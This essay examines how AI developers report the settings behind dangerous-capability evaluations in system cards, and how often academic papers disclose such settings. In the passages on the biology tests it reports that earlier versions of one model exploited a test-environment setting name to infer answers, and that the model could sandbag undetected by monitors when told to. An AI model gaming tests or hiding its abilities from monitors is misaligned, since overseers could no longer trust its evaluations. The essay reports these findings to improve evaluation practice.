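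Part of Anthropic's margin comes from assuming the worst. Anthropic found it hard to say with full confidence whether Opus 5 could significantly help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons, a level it calls CB-1, so it treated the model as if it could. This is a sensible way to handle weak evidence, and it means Anthropic doesn't need to claim that the model lacks this ability. But it does make that claim for CB-2, the level for novel weapons.

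That claim depends on how Anthropic defines CB-2 as well as on its tests. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.8*, objects that version 3.3 of the policy made the level harder to reach. The level used to cover models that could significantly help people develop novel weapons, but it now covers only models that could stand in for scarce, world-leading specialists. In the system card, Anthropic called the change a clarification, but a model could help a great deal without replacing a specialist, so "not CB-2" is now a weaker claim. Readers comparing it across system cards have to check which version of the policy applied.

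At all three companies, employees decide whether the search was sufficient. Outside testers can contribute evidence but cannot veto the decision.

### What OpenAI discloses about GPT-6 Astra

In the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published on 3 September, OpenAI concludes that the model reaches Critical, the company's highest danger level, in cybersecurity. In biology, OpenAI treats the model as High, the level below, and concludes that it doesn't reach Critical. A model is Critical in biology if it could help an expert develop a highly dangerous novel threat, or could complete the whole process without human help.

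The table shows what OpenAI discloses where it describes the tests. "Not given" means that the description of the tests doesn't include the detail.

| Detail | Biology, High level | Biology, Critical level | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature, top-p, top-k | Not given | Not given | Not given |
| Answers or attempts per task | Not given | Not given | Five on one test, one and four on another, otherwise mostly not given |
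| Token budget | Not given, though OpenAI estimates costs | Not given | One test has a limit and reports success by tokens used |
| Tools | Not given | Python and specialist software or web search on some tests | Source code, debuggers and other tools, depending on the test |
| Model version | Released model, with refusals counted as correct | Released and helpful-only versions | Helpful-only version not mentioned |
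| Fine-tuning on the test task | Not given | Not given | Not given |
| Outside tester | SecureBio | SecureBio | Irregular |
| Outside tester's working time | Not given | Not given | Not given |

A claim that a model can do something needs few of these details. In one cybersecurity test, OpenAI's experts asked Astra to find and exploit unknown flaws in a widely used browser and an operating system, and supervised it without giving it ideas. OpenAI states that the model ran at its highest reasoning effort with web access and up to 64 subagents (copies working on parts of the task). It broke into the operating system within 12 hours. The browser took 29 hours, and then another 12 because the first version turned out to lack some security protections. If these accounts are accurate, Astra has the capability, however many other runs failed.

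Irregular's results show that failures are harder to interpret. Irregular saw no successful attack on fully hardened targets, and Astra solved none of the seven most difficult challenges in one of Irregular's test suites. But OpenAI doesn't state how many attempts Astra made at each challenge. If Astra tried a challenge once and failed, the upper limit on its success rate there would be 95%, at 95% confidence. More failed attempts would lower that limit. Readers also can't tell whether Irregular's targets were harder than OpenAI's or whether the model had less time.

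The most useful disclosures report results at several levels of effort. On SRE-Bench, where a model has to work out how 262 programs function without seeing their source code, OpenAI reports results for one attempt and for the best of four, so readers can judge how much retries help. With four attempts, Astra solved 99.2% of the tasks and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved 68.7%.

OpenAI takes a similar approach to refusals. When it tests multi-turn attempts to get past the safeguards, it counts the model as safe at a budget of $n$ attempts only if all $n$ fail, and it reports how the result changes as $n$ grows. It does not describe scoring its biology questions this way, although someone looking for a dangerous fact can also ask for it repeatedly.

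### Reading the biology scores

One of the High-level tests has 322 virology questions, each with several statements that may be true or false. The model gets credit for a question only if it picks all the true statements and no false ones. Astra scored 55.78%, well above OpenAI's threshold of 31%, which is an estimate of what the top fifth of experts would score.

That score amounts to 179.6 of the 322 questions. Each answer gets full credit or none, so one answer per question would give a whole number. Unless OpenAI left some questions out, the score must be an average over several answers per question. Five answers per question would fit both this score and another that OpenAI reports for the same test, but so would some larger numbers. The average also doesn't show how many questions Astra got right at least once, which is what matters for a user who keeps trying and can recognise the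 right answer.

Refusals also complicate the scores. Astra scored 63.3% on a 60-question multiple-choice test of practical laboratory knowledge, below the 80% threshold. When OpenAI counted every refusal or evasive answer as correct, the score rose to 90%. That works out to 38 correct answers, 16 refusals or evasive answers, and six wrong answers.

OpenAI calls the adjusted score a conservative upper bound. It is an upper limit on how the model would have scored in this test without refusals, but not on what the model knows. Another attempt, a better prompt or more reasoning might have turned some of the six wrong answers into right ones. SecureBio, the non-profit that tested Astra's biological capabilities, excludes refused questions instead. On OpenAI's 60 questions, that method would give 38 out of 44, or 86%. Both methods put Astra above the threshold, but the choice between them could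 change the conclusion if a result were closer.

After this adjustment, the model scored above the threshold on three of the four High-level tests, and OpenAI treats it as High as a precaution. The missing settings therefore matter little at this level, because more elicitation effort could only have strengthened the conclusion.

Missing details about elicitation effort matter more for the claim that Astra isn't Critical. That claim rests on four tests in which the model predicts the results of laboratory experiments, such as how a mutation changes a protein. On the closest test, Astra scored 0.528 against a threshold of 0.600, and it fell further short on the other three. Three of the tests use unpublished data, so the model is unlikely to have seen their answers. OpenAI also ran a helpful-only version, which did slightly better than the released model on two tests and slightly worse on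 one. But without the number of runs, the time allowed or the token budget, a reader can't judge whether more effort would have closed the 0.072 gap on the closest test.

The thresholds are also uncertain. OpenAI set them for three of the four tests after internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, and it says that doing so was difficult. Although 0.528 is below the 0.600 threshold, readers cannot verify that a model scoring 0.59 would be safe.

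A fifth test, which OpenAI is retiring, shows how a low score can mislead. The model had to find the one protein in a group of five that would bind to a target, without being told there was only one. Astra scored 0.0% and its predecessor 7.6%. Picking one protein at random would be right a fifth of the time, so Astra's zero may reflect how it answered, for example by naming several proteins, more than its knowledge of proteins. OpenAI also found that some earlier versions of the model had used the name of a setting in the test environment to work out how many proteins were correct. Readers know this only because OpenAI examined the records of the runs and published what it found.

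OpenAI also reports that Astra, when instructed to underperform on a test, could do so without being caught, even by monitors designed to detect sandbagging. The absence of visible sandbagging is therefore weaker evidence that any low score reflects the model's real ability. This doesn't show that Astra held back in the biology tests, since the finding comes largely from experiments in which OpenAI told the model to evade monitoring. Fine-tuning on correct demonstrations from the test task would be a stronger check, but OpenAI's descriptions of the four tests don't mention it.

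Outside testing adds some protection against mistakes by the developer. SecureBio tested both an early version of Astra and a helpful-only one, with OpenAI's safety classifiers switched off. On one of SecureBio's biosecurity tests, the helpful-only version averaged almost the same as its predecessor (0.728 compared with 0.726), but one of its answers was the first SecureBio had ever seen to earn full marks on both criteria, which the averages alone would not have shown. Reviewers doubted that the answer would work reliably in practice.

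### Anthropic's claims by comparison

Anthropic's recent inability claims rely on comparisons with its earlier models. In Anthropic's automated tests on chemical and biological weapons, Claude Opus 5, released on 24 July 2026, did about as well as Claude Mythos 5 and slightly better on some tests. Anthropic still judged Mythos 5 the stronger model in this field, based on evidence beyond these scores, and concluded that Opus 5 wasn't CB-2 either.

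Claude Opus 5.5 followed on 22 September. Anthropic reports that it differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and still had several of the weaknesses that had kept that model below CB-2. To check this, a reader needs the test results for Mythos 5.1. If those tests missed a capability, the newer model's tests may have missed it too, because comparing two models under the same settings doesn't show what either would do under better settings.

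When two models are compared to see which is more dangerous, a test error that affects both may largely cancel out. Comparison also saves effort on models that have no new capabilities. But it supports the claim that a model is "no more dangerous than Mythos 5.1" much better than the claim that it "lacks the capability".

Test results also depend on which version of the model is tested. In the Opus 5 system card, Anthropic states that all results come from the final model with its safeguards unless it specifies otherwise. A model with safeguards may have refused to answer, so readers have to check whether a test was an exception before treating a low score as a lack of knowledge. Anthropic ran most of the tests internally, and the UK's AI Security Institute contributed a test on simulated networks.

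Other releases report less. In *Claude Opus 4.5*, thezvi complained that Google's card for Gemini 3 Pro described its tests only briefly and often left out the results. Anthropic's card for Opus 4.5 ran to about 150 pages, but thezvi found several tests without results there too.

Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* lists the AI Security Institute, Frontier Design and METR as outside testers of Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which were released in November 2026. The list doesn't show how hard the testers looked, because a team that had two days with the released model would be listed the same way as one that had six weeks with a helpful-only version.

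Fable 5.2 also shows why a reader may need to know the decoding settings even when users can't change them. According to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), Anthropic tells developers who use the model through its API to leave out temperature, top-p and top-k. If the service always uses Anthropic's own values, a test with those values covers what users can do. Outsiders can then check a claim about the service by sampling from it, but they can't check a claim about the model itself this way.

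### Corrections

Publishing settings also makes errors easier to find. On 3 June 2026, six days after releasing the system card for Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic corrected a section that had reported a limit of one million tokens when the model's budget was actually unlimited. Readers of the original text could have underestimated how much computation the result took.

OpenAI also made a correction on 22 September, revising Astra's scores on the medical benchmark HealthBench because it had run the test with the wrong configuration. Neither correction concerned a test for dangerous knowledge, but similar mistakes could happen in those tests. An outsider is more likely to notice one if the developer has published the configuration.

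### How often academic papers disclose their settings

Academic researchers have fewer reasons for secrecy than companies do, but most of their papers also leave out important settings. *Frontier Lag*, the 2026 audit, covers 18,574 papers that tested language models in fields such as medicine, law, education and programming. The auditors could obtain the full text of about a quarter of these papers and check which details it contained. The table gives the share of papers that disclosed each detail, counting only papers to which that detail applied.

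| Detail | Papers that disclosed it |
|---|---|
| How the model was prompted | 71.9% |
| Whether reasoning was switched on | 21.2% |
| When the test took place | 18.4% |
| Whether the model had tools | 5.6% |
| Every setting in the audit that applied | 1.2% |

The share of papers that disclosed every setting rose from 0.6% in 2023 to only 3.0% in 2026. None of the 705 papers on education did so. Abstracts are even less informative. Of 1,044 papers that tested a model capable of reasoning, only 2.2% stated in the abstract whether reasoning was switched on.

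Many papers may also omit the number of samples. *Frontier Lag* cites an earlier audit of 159 papers from leading medical journals, in which 96.9% gave the model's version but only 15.1% explained how they dealt with randomness in its answers. Without that explanation, readers can't tell whether a wrong answer was the model's only attempt or its usual response.

These omissions matter because readers may take a failure in one configuration as a failure of AI in general. The audit estimates that 52.5% of abstracts draw their conclusions about "AI" or language models as a class. The typical paper also tested a model well behind the best one available at the time, by roughly the difference between two generations. (For papers that stated the date of their tests, the gap was only about a third as large, so part of it may come from the way the auditors estimated missing dates.)

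The audit used a language model to extract details from the papers, and any disclosure it missed would make the disclosure rates too low. The papers with full text also included a larger share of work on medicine and education than the whole set did. Few of them are likely to concern dangerous capabilities, so the rates can't be applied to system cards. But they do show that research papers on language models often leave out settings, even when the subject is harmless.

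### Why developers withhold details

Developers have good reasons to keep some of the material secret. Test questions about weapons and the model's answers may contain dangerous information. OpenAI withheld the names of the products Astra broke into, along with the detailed configurations and methods, because the flaws might not have been fixed yet.

Publishing the questions can also spoil the test, since later models may learn the answers in training. OpenAI suspects something similar inflated Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench, which uses known flaws in a browser component. In one task, the model failed to exploit the flaw it was given, then used a different published flaw from memory. For this reason, OpenAI keeps its practical laboratory questions private and built a second version of ExploitBench from flaws disclosed after the model's training data ended.

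These reasons apply to questions, answers and methods, but much less to the temperature, the number of answers per question or the token budget. "We drew 1,000 answers to each of 300 questions at a temperature of 1" gives an attacker no dangerous fact and a future model nothing to memorise. A company can publish such settings without the sensitive details, as OpenAI did when it described the browser test. It left out the product and the technique but published the reasoning effort, the number of subagents and the hours.

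Developers have reason to withhold some details from public reports. If a developer reported that a certain kind of dangerous answer appeared once in 3,000 attempts, attackers would learn that repeated attempts can work. Exact prompts might help them too, and a detailed description of the test environment could help a later model recognise it. A developer can leave these details out, or give them only to a regulator or an outside evaluator, and still publish how many answers it sampled.

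Space isn't much of an obstacle either. *Frontier Lag* proposes a checklist for academic papers whose three core items are the exact model version, the kind of capability claimed and whether reasoning was on. It estimates that these would take about 500 characters, or two sentences. A report on a test for dangerous knowledge needs a few more items: the decoding settings, the number of answers, the token budget, any fine-tuning, and the access and time that outside testers had. A reader who knew the number of answers and hits for each question could calculate the upper limit on $q$ without seeing the questions.
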